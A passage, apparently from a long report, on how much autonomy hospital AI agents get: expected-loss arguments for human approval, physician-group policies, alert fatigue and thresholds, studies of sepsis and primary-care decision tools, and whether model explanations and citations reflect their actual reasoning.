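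The calculation also combines losses borne by different people. A patient suffers the harm from a wrong action, while the hospital pays for the nurse's time. If the hospital leaves out *R* and counts only what happens to patients, the break-even catch rate in the starting case drops from 0.48 to 0.38. A catch rate of 0.45 would then be enough to justify approval, but it would not be enough with *R* included. Managers should calculate the break-even rate both ways and state which one they used.

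The formula leaves out consent. A patient may object to software deciding on her treatment even if it would decide well. KFF reports polling that suggests more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does a final review. That is a reason to keep the review for some decisions even where it catches few errors, but the hospital then has to be honest about what the review involves. Telling a patient that a doctor checked the order would be misleading if the doctor accepted it in two seconds.

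Expected loss is also the same for a hundred separate mistakes over a year as for a hundred identical mistakes in one night. Software can produce the second kind, because a faulty update affects every ward at once. Even a mediocre reviewer would probably notice something strange after the first few mistakes and raise the alarm. This is a reason to cap the number of actions the agent can take in an hour, regardless of the expected loss from each one.

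Finally, somebody has to choose *H*, the number of unnecessary blood tests that are as bad as one patient with fluid in her lungs, because no measurement can establish it. Doctors, nurses and patients may give very different answers, so the hospital should ask all of them. It should do this before it looks at the results, because afterwards it could easily adjust the number to get the answer it prefers.

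### Insulin pumps that act alone

Medicine already accepts autonomous action in at least one dangerous treatment, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A closed-loop system links a wearable glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and its software adjusts the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval. In 2016, the FDA approved the first hybrid version, in which the wearer still has to tell the system about meals.

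The possibility of severe harm doesn't by itself rule out autonomy. An automated insulin pump is acceptable, even though too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, because each adjustment is small and the sensor soon shows its effect. Nobody can take back delivered insulin, but the software can reduce the next dose, and the wearer can eat something sweet. The system also has a narrow scope and sounds an alarm when glucose goes too low.

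Requiring approval for each adjustment would also be unworkable. A system that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the wearer is asleep. In terms of the calculation, each wrong step does little harm, while the burden of delay and review would be very large.

Waiting for clinicians can delay effective treatment even when decisions are less frequent. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56. The trial involved dose changes over weeks, not the changes a pump makes every few minutes, but the difference suggests how much time patients can lose between appointments.

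Intravenous fluids lack most of the features that make an insulin pump safe. A bag can hold a litre, and no sensor on an ordinary ward reports every five minutes whether fluid is collecting in the lungs. The patient can't correct an overdose herself, as a pump user can by drinking juice. She probably didn't choose the agent either, whereas pump users have usually agreed to the device and learned how to use it. An agent that gave fluids in small amounts, with a compulsory reassessment after each, would be closer to the pump. But a nurse or doctor would have to do each reassessment, so the agent would act alone only for short periods.

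### What the ward agent should do alone

The agent should be able to stay silent or message the nurse without approval. Requiring approval for a message would interrupt a person anyway, because somebody would have to read the request.

The lactate test is the best candidate for autonomous action that affects the patient, because a wrong order does little harm while a late one can delay treatment. If the agent is accurate and its regulatory authorisation covers placing orders, notice and undo is a sensible arrangement. The nurse sees the order at once and can cancel it before drawing blood. Somebody has to go to the bedside anyway, and may notice there that the patient is fine or has refused more tests.

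This permission needs limits. A single test does trivial harm, but an agent that ordered one every hour for the same patient would do real harm and keep the nurse and the laboratory busy all night. The hospital should cap the number of tests per patient and exclude people receiving only comfort care. Where the agent is less accurate, as it may be for dialysis patients, it can go back to drafting the order.

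A doctor should approve the agent's draft fluid orders before they are carried out. A wrong order can cause severe harm that staff can't easily reverse, and the agent may be least accurate for the patients at greatest risk. The main objection is that a patient in shock can die while the draft waits for a doctor. But a hospital can shorten the wait without removing the approval. The agent can page the doctor directly and then page a second doctor if the first doesn't respond within five minutes, and nurses can still follow the ward's existing emergency procedures.

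For dialysis patients, the agent probably shouldn't even draft a fluid order. In the invented test, staff caught only eight of 20 such errors, and a ready-made order makes the wrong choice the easiest. It would be safer for the agent to report the readings, state that the patient is on dialysis and ask a doctor to examine the patient.

### Whether a doctor should always decide

These recommendations would be too permissive for some doctors' organisations. The AMA says its House of Delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, lists further conditions: AI tools should be part of a physician-led team, work at the direction of the treating physician, and have auditable data that show they are safe and effective.

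The Texas Medical Association, whose proposal led to those conditions, opposes using AI to diagnose or prescribe independently, or to replace a physician in managing care. Philip Bernard, who chairs its committee on health technology, told Pierce that autonomous agents with no human in the loop would eventually break down the patient-physician relationship. A resolution proposed to the AMA (2026) in March would write a similar rule into model legislation and try to stop state medical boards from licensing AI "providers".

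The argument for having a doctor decide is strongest when the decision depends on what the patient wants or on something missing from the record. A clinician writing for the Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, recalled moments in intensive care when the data looked stable but they sensed otherwise: "AI saw stable data. I saw the patient." AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), written with the Digital Medicine Society, likewise keeps physicians responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to the patient's goals. It does accept that individual tasks will change, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports.

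That is a good reason to have someone examine the patient before starting fluids, but a weaker reason to have a doctor in another building approve a blood test, because that doctor can't see the patient either. Clinical instinct is also hard to assess from memory, since people remember the times they were right better than the nights they worried for nothing. In several experiments, doctors accepted most of the wrong advice they were supposed to check, so their approval may not supply the judgement that the AMA wants to protect.

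The disagreement about the lactate test may be smaller than it seems. Hospitals already let nurses carry out some tests under standing orders, which a doctor signs in advance for any patient who meets set criteria. An agent that followed a similar order could arguably be working at the direction of a physician, even though no physician approved each test. The analogy is imperfect, because a nurse is a licensed professional who can see when the criteria don't fit the patient. But the AMA's own October framework is more compatible with such an arrangement than the June policy is, because it includes the principle that authority can grow with evidence.

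#### Autonomy within fixed limits

Others would let agents act within limits and keep certain decisions for people. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), call this bounded autonomy. The agent may take only predefined actions, such as searching records, retrieving guidelines or doing calculations, and needs explicit human approval for any high-impact action. Dinc and Ardic report that current applications mostly gather and prepare information, and leave final decisions and interventions to clinicians.

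This approach lets staff know in advance what the agent can do, but it is hard to decide what counts as high impact. A lactate test looks minor, yet a high result may lead a doctor to start antibiotics and move the patient to intensive care. A cautious committee could put almost everything on the list, and the agent would again only write drafts that nobody reads. The five criteria and the loss calculation are more useful here than the label because they require the committee to explain each entry.

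*Beyond the Exam*, an essay on governing autonomous clinical systems, proposes ethical redlines, meaning areas of decision-making that must stay under human authority no matter how capable the AI becomes. It argues that tests can show whether a system performs like a physician, but not whether anyone can hold it accountable as they would a physician.

This differs from the AMA's October framework. If authority depends on evidence, enough evidence could eventually justify letting an agent start fluids, whereas a redline around treatment would forbid it whatever the evidence. A redline does little harm while people make better decisions than the software. If that changes, it would do more, because some patients would suffer harm that the software could have prevented. Defenders of a redline might accept that harm for a decision such as withdrawing life support, where almost everybody would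 want a person to answer for the choice, but it is hard to see why they should accept it for a blood test.

State medical boards may soon influence such limits. According to KFF, their national federation began work in early October on recommendations for AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct physician supervision. The recommendations won't be binding, but boards and legislators could build on them.

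#### The claim that AI alone will be better

The most direct challenge to human review came in August 2026 from a JAMA viewpoint, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI, in cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

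Some of the performance gaps they cite are large. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another comparison, using 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. However, those physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access that doctors normally have.

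For a ward agent, the most important part of the argument concerns people checking an AI that performs better than they do. The JAMA article cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people alone were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

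The paper offers two explanations. People tend to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose some skill, as researchers have observed among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. The paper compares medicine with chess, where teams of a human and a computer were once stronger than a computer alone but had lost that advantage by 2017.

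In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time will tend to introduce errors rather than find them. A simple calculation partly supports him. Of 1,000 suggestions, 999 would be right and one wrong. If reviewers rejected 5% of the right suggestions and caught 60% of the wrong ones, they would reject about 50 right suggestions and catch 0.6 wrong ones on average.

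Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how much harm the errors do. With the same invented losses for delay, rejection and review as before, requiring approval would still be worthwhile if the loss from a wrong action exceeded about 4,200, or roughly 200 times the benefit lost when a reviewer rejects a right one. That figure is absurd for a lactate test but plausible for a treatment that could kill a patient who would otherwise have recovered. Comparisons based on average accuracy can't settle the question, because they usually weight all mistakes equally.

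The evidence also comes mostly from simulated cases, as the JAMA authors acknowledge. They also list a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat the AI, including in cases with atypical features, according to Medical Economics. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven", according to Southwick. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but compares these tasks to licensing exams and says they don't cover the breadth of clinical practice.

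In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that most of the studies behind the JAMA argument measure processes, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and hospitals have learned over decades that better processes don't always lead to healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial tested AI as an assistant to clinicians, so it doesn't refute a claim about AI working alone, but it does show that a hospital can't assume a better-chosen lactate test will mean fewer deaths.

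Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, answered that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That is true of medicine as a whole, but a hospital gives an agent particular actions, some of which are little more than tasks.

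The JAMA argument is therefore most convincing for narrow, frequent actions with limited potential for harm, provided that the agent is better than the staff at deciding when to take them. This must be true for the hospital's own patients, which a diagnostic benchmark cannot establish. Emanuel himself told Southwick that AI needs more testing in real clinical situations, and that unresolved questions of regulation, liability and payment are holding such studies back. For the lactate test, a hospital could randomly assign wards either to approve each order first or to be notified of it and able to undo it, then compare unnecessary tests, time to treatment and deaths.

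## Deciding when the agent should interrupt

An agent that can only message nurses can still cause harm by messaging them too often. Each needless message takes a nurse away from another patient, and after too many, the nurse may stop reading the important ones. An agent that sends fewer messages avoids this but misses more patients who need help.

### Missed cases and false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the agent flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it does not flag. Nurses mostly notice the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

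Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in a bed for one day), and the patient deteriorates on 20 of them. The agent sends at most one alert per patient-day. The table compares two settings of its alarm threshold.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alerts | 20 × 0.80 = 16 | 20 × 0.60 = 12 |
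| Missed cases | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 980 × 0.05 = 49 | 980 × 0.01 = about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 16 ÷ 65 = 25% | 12 ÷ 22 = 55% |

Three of every four alerts are false, even at a specificity of 95%, because so few patients deteriorate. The strict setting produces 39 fewer false alerts than the sensitive one but misses four more patients, so the sensitive setting causes about ten more needless interruptions for each extra patient it finds.

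The positive predictive value also changes with the ward. With the sensitive setting, a quiet ward with five deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days would get four true alerts and about 50 false ones, a value of 7%. An intensive care unit with 100 deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days would get 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, a value of 64%. A vendor's figure from intensive care therefore doesn't show what value to expect on a general ward.

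Buyers should also ask whether the specificity applies to each check or to each day. An agent that rechecks each patient every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so 95% specificity per check could mean nearly five false alerts per patient per day.

### How false alerts drown out true ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond less to alerts after receiving too many that are wrong or irrelevant. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but the same nurse can be prone to both. She may ignore most of the agent's messages and trust the ones she opens.

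It can also be a reasonable response to experience. If each alert is independent of the last, the sensitive setting has an 18% chance of producing six false alerts in a row, compared with less than 1% for the strict one. A nurse who has just responded to six false alerts has some reason to finish her drug round before she responds to the seventh alert.

This means the more sensitive agent can help fewer patients. Suppose nurses act promptly on 90% of alerts from the strict setting but only 60% from the sensitive one. They would reach 10.8 of the 20 deteriorating patients with the strict setting and 9.6 with the sensitive one. The sensitive setting would reach more patients only if nurses acted promptly on at least 68% of its alerts. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own and should do so before accepting that more sensitivity is always safer.

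### Weighing the benefit against the interruption

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Bui and Evangelopoulos summarise them as weighing the expected benefit of acting, the burden of interrupting, and the benefit of leaving the user in control. They restate this as a rule for choosing among several actions. The software should take the action whose expected usefulness most exceeds the burden of interrupting, and stay silent if none does.

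The rule can also decide how loudly to interrupt. Let *q* be the probability that the patient is deteriorating, and suppose that reaching her early is worth 50 units. A text message costs the nurse 2 units and has a 50% chance of reaching her in time. A phone call costs 10 units and has a 90% chance. Then:

Expected value of a message = 0.5 × 50*q* − 2 = 25*q* − 2

Expected value of a call = 0.9 × 50*q* − 10 = 45*q* − 10

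With these invented numbers, the agent should stay silent when *q* is below 8%, send a message when it is between 8% and 40%, and call when it is above 40%.

The rule applies to each alert separately, while the positive predictive value is an average. Overall, 25% of the sensitive setting's alerts are true, but only four of the 43 extra alerts it produces are, or 9%. If the agent sent all 43 as messages, they would be barely worth sending, and some would fall below the 8% threshold.

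All this depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. If patients it scores at 40% deteriorate only 10% of the time, it will make phone calls where a message would do. Interruptions are also more disruptive at some moments than others, and the agent may not detect that a nurse is preparing a dangerous drug. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study of programmers in which delaying suggestions based on earlier feedback raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. A ward agent could hold a low-risk message until the end of a drug round, but it can't wait long when sepsis is likely.

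The calculation also treats each interruption as a separate event. But a false alert can make a nurse slower to answer the next one, so a hospital should give false alerts more weight than the few minutes they take would justify.

Bui and Evangelopoulos want agents to learn when to speak from which interruptions users accept or dismiss. On a ward this is risky, because a nurse may dismiss a correct alert when she is busy or already knows about the patient. An agent that learned from those dismissals could give the fewest alerts on the busiest shifts. The hospital should instead adjust the threshold by checking alerts against what happened to the patients.

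### Who gets the alert, and how

A full 500-bed hospital reaches 1,000 patient-days in two days, so the sensitive setting would produce about 32 alerts a day. Each of 20 wards would receive fewer than two a day on average. A single central response nurse would receive more than one an hour, most of them false. She might become very good at judging them, but she would also be the most exposed to alert fatigue.

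Accurate alerts can fail if they go to someone who can't act on them quickly. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one US hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time made no difference to either outcome. One possible reason, which the trial did not establish, is that a manager has to find the bedside nurse before anything happens.

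Paging had mixed results in another study in the same review. Evans and colleagues studied two wards before and after the introduction of pager alerts from a system that checked patients every five minutes. On the ward with older, sicker patients, deaths fell while emergency team calls and intensive care transfers rose. There was no change on the other ward. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the result suggests testing an alert channel on several kinds of ward.

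For the sepsis agent, a sensible starting point would be:

| Estimated risk | Who is alerted | Channel | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly raised | Nobody in particular | A marker on the ward's patient list | It stays there until the next review |
| Moderate | The patient's own nurse | A message she can postpone | It returns after a set time, then goes to the nurse in charge |
| High | The nurse and the responsible doctor | A call or page | It goes to a second doctor after five minutes |

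The agent should send one message about a problem and update that message, rather than send a new one with each abnormal reading. If a doctor has already started treating the patient for sepsis, the agent should stay quiet unless it has something new to report.

### CONCERN: using the nurses' own worry

CONCERN, an early warning system developed in the United States, looks for signs that a nurse is worried about a patient. A worried nurse may check the patient more often or add comments to the chart, and these patterns can appear before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that colleagues rarely read such comments, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene. CONCERN turns the patterns into a risk score for the whole care team, particularly nurses and physicians.

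This could help with the problem the Jordanian nurse described, of carrying risk without authority. A doctor who sees a raised score has a reason to ask the nurse what she has noticed, even if she hesitated to call.

The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a year-long cluster-randomised trial at two sites to measure deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care transfers and readmissions. Rossetti and colleagues reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covering 74 randomised hospital units and about 60,000 patient stays. In the units with CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, stays were 11.2% shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent.

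This is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies of most warning systems. Staff acting sooner could explain both the increase in transfers and the drop in deaths, but a hospital with few intensive care beds would need to plan for the extra transfers. The system's developers ran the trial, so an independent replication would be valuable.

CONCERN also depends on nurses writing their own notes. Charting is one of the tasks nurses would most like to hand to software, but if an agent filled in the record at regular intervals, the pattern that reveals their worry might disappear. A hospital that wants both tools should check whether CONCERN's warnings still work after it automates charting.

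### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure in this field is Epic's sepsis model, supplied with its electronic record. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a large test. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis.

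Even the correct alerts often came too late to help. Only 183 of the patients the system flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the alert might have improved. That ratio measures a system's usefulness better than the positive predictive value, which counts an alert as correct even if the doctor has already ordered the antibiotics.

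Epic has since revised the model to rely less on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as antibiotic orders, and hospitals can now train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures describe the older version, so a hospital shouldn't use them to reject the current one or any other sepsis agent. They do show that wide adoption is not evidence of accuracy, and that a hospital should count how often an alert arrives before staff have acted.

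### Graded alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work during a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda replaced this version with one that runs in the background.

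The new tool checks the record each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell signals advice she can ignore. A red pop-up stops her until she acknowledges it, but she still makes the decision.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In an early design, acknowledging one red alert set off another check, which kept users in a loop of pop-ups. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those and kept it strict for missing vital signs.

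#### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and ran it invisibly for the rest. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

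Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits from this later period found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and co-wrote the report, and the physicians often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error. Patients in the group with the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better.

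Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts may have helped, but it counts every disagreement with the tool as a failure. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Because the tool reads only the record, clinicians can also clear some alerts by typing more, without changing the treatment. A ward that copied this approach should keep both the unresolved-alert rates and its override log out of appraisals.

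Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment alert was green, compared with 68% where it was red, so a green alert did not prove that treatment was safe. An alert can also fail because nobody sees it. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Alerts did not always appear on screen at that time, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen these ones.

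#### Later results

In an internal audit of 100 cases, Penda found no unsafe advice from the first version. Outside physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record.

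A randomised trial, which Ranji cites in his reply to the JAMA article, has now tested the newer version. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement.

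A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason for the low uptake. A hospital that buys an accurate agent but does nothing to encourage staff to use it should expect uptake closer to the trial's than to the earlier rollout's.

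A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Individual cases like this show how much a good interruption can help, but not how many poor interruptions the tool also made.

### Testing whether a model volunteers a warning

A hospital choosing a language model for its agent will want to know whether the model points out problems nobody asked about. BehaviorBench, the test that Kim and colleagues introduced with their autonomy scale, is meant to measure this. It contains 142,496 tasks based on 6,876 published case reports. Some involve retrieving a fact from the record, while the proactive ones involve finding an omission, correcting an error or predicting the next clinical step.

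A majority vote of three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek scored 98.2% on factual and other reactive tasks and 94.3% on proactive ones. The proactive scores ranged from 82.5% for predicting the next step to 98.5% for reconciling conflicting interpretations, with 89.5% for spotting omissions. Telling the models explicitly when to be proactive did not help.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small open model to label each response as reactive or proactive before writing it. The model scored 95.1% at spotting omissions, compared with 88.5% after ordinary training. But its average across all proactive tasks rose by only 1.5 points, and it got slightly worse at judging whether care met accepted standards.

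These scores are weak evidence of how a model would behave on a ward. Another language model wrote the tasks, and two physicians checked the tasks for only ten cases. Three doctors later reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks, a tiny fraction of the total. The cases come from a journal that favours unusual diagnoses, and the set leaves out nursing shift notes, which a sepsis agent would need to read.

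The multiple-choice format of the tasks is a bigger problem. As with the allergy example, the questions don't test whether the model can choose when to speak, and it loses no marks for interrupting a nurse without good reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model sometimes raises too many warnings and causes alert fatigue, which its high score doesn't reflect.

A better test would give the agent whole recorded shifts, most of them uneventful, and count both the warnings it missed and the ones nobody needed. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe a benchmark, PROBE, that scores agents on false interruptions and missed opportunities. A clinical version would also have to record when each warning came, since a sepsis alert is of little use an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics.

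## Explaining and recording the agent's actions

Most experiments on explaining AI deal only with the reasons for an output. Staff also want to know what the agent is doing, what it will do next and what it has changed. Mache and colleagues call all of this, including the reasons, operational transparency.

### Before, during and after an action

Before the agent acts, staff need to know its reasons and the facts that would change its advice. If it recommends fluids, its reasons might be a blood pressure of 88/50 and a raised lactate, but kidney failure, heart failure or fluid the patient has already received could each make the order wrong. A doctor can already see the low blood pressure, so reminding her of these exceptions may help her more than giving her more reasons to agree.

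While the agent is acting, staff need to be able to control it more than they need to know its reasons. The screen needs a stop button beside the agent's current and next steps, and staff must know whether the button stops one order, everything the agent is doing for one patient, or the agent on the whole ward. Stopping the agent partway can leave a task half done. For example, if the agent cancels a routine blood test to replace it with an urgent one, and a nurse stops it before it orders the urgent test, the patient gets neither.

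After the agent acts, staff need to see everything that changed and how to undo it. One decision can produce an order, a note in the record, a job for the laboratory and a repeat test six hours later. Cancelling the order may leave the repeat test in place, so the agent should group its changes by decision and let staff reverse them together. Cancelling an order for fluids doesn't stop a bag that is already running, so an "undo" button would be misleading. The screen should remind the nurse to stop the infusion at the bedside and call a doctor.

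### What each kind of explanation can show

Vendors use "explainable" for several quite different things.

| Kind of explanation | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cited chart data | Readings that staff can check against the patient | Whether the agent missed something important |
| Cited guidelines | Where a general recommendation comes from | Whether the recommendation fits this patient |
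| Feature weights | Which inputs moved the model's risk score most | Whether those inputs have anything to do with the cause of the illness |
| Stated confidence | How likely the agent is to be right, if the hospital has checked the figure against outcomes | Why the agent is confident, or whether this patient is unusual |
| Log of tool calls | What the agent searched for or calculated, and what came back | Why it chose those searches and how it weighed the results |
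| The model's own account | An argument that a clinician can check for mistakes | Whether that argument produced the output |

Feature weights suit models that calculate a score from a fixed list of inputs. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review that covers AI in cancer and heart care, describes the two most widely used methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the original around one prediction, and its results can depend on how the software varies the inputs. Both methods show how inputs affect the model's prediction, which may differ from how they affect the patient's health. For example, the CONCERN warning system uses how often nurses check a patient, but checking her less often wouldn't improve her health.

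Clinicians tend to like these weights when they confirm what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, many participants said that the SHAP charts matched their clinical experience. This agreement is weak evidence that a model is right, since it can weigh all the expected factors and still be wrong about a particular patient. An unexpected weight might be more useful if it leads someone to find a faulty reading. The participants also asked for normal ranges beside each value, which would be easy to add.

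#### A model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can write a fluent explanation of any output, including a wrong one. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. Each model answered 150 medical exam questions and cited clinical concepts as reasons for each answer. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

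The models may still have used the other reasons. A patient with a fever, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure still looks septic without the fever, so an answer with several good reasons can stay the same when any one of them is removed. Bolla and colleagues also found that wrong answers depended on the cited concepts more than right ones did (39.8% compared with 21.2%). But when a model has low confidence, its answer may change whenever someone repeats the question, and this method would count such a change as evidence that the missing concept mattered.

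Their comparison between models is harder to dismiss, because pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time while the concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. Different wording for the same idea may explain some of the gap. Still, a hospital that has a second model check the agent's draft should not take agreement as proof that the stated reasons are sound.

An obviously bad explanation can help clinicians recognize bad advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a model that suggested a large volume of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. Its reasoning was incoherent and it could not support its conclusion with evidence, which gave physicians a reason to reject the advice. The same suggestion would have been more dangerous with a polished argument and a guideline reference.

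#### Citations that match the topic but not the patient

On average, citations help indicate whether the software's answer is right. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the software was right on 92.9% of questions where physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% where they judged that none did. But citations can mislead physicians when the software is wrong. Physicians who had initially answered correctly usually gave up their answer when a source seemed to support the software's wrong one, but did so in only two of 25 cases when no source seemed to.

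The comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed well supported, so other differences between the cases could have contributed. But the mechanism is plausible, because a source can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, an agent might cite a sepsis guideline that recommends early fluids. A doctor who opens the link will find that recommendation, which is sound evidence for most patients but doesn't establish that a patient on dialysis should have the fluids. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

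### Whether visible tool use earns trust

An agent can also show its work by listing its searches and calculations as it makes them. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians trust this more than written reasoning alone. Three physicians judged the models' answers to 315 cases with images, drawn from sources such as licensing exams and textbooks. The "agentic" model was OpenAI's o3 with tools for searching the literature, analysing images and calculating clinical scores. The "reasoning" model was o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, an older model, answered without giving any reasoning.

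The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84% of cases. When they ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, they put the agentic model first in 49% of cases, the reasoning model in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%. Their most common reason for trusting the agentic model's reasoning was that it cited literature or guidelines.

One case shows the appeal of an agent that checks its own recommendations. A woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heart rhythm, and the reasoning model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. The agentic model also chose adenosine at first, then searched for whether it was safe in asthma, found a guideline warning against it and switched to verapamil. A ward agent that checked every fluid order against the patient's kidney function would avoid its most dangerous mistake.

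More trust is an improvement only if it is trust in correct answers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Yan and colleagues report.

| Model | Ranked first when right | Ranked first when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 105 of 110 (95%) | 49 of 205 (24%) |
| Reasoning | 33 of 70 (47%) | 67 of 245 (27%) |

The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, which makes the apparent finding that trust rose almost entirely where it was warranted less certain. When all three answers were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as trusted. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as distrusted. This could explain much of the apparent distrust of the reasoning model's correct answers.

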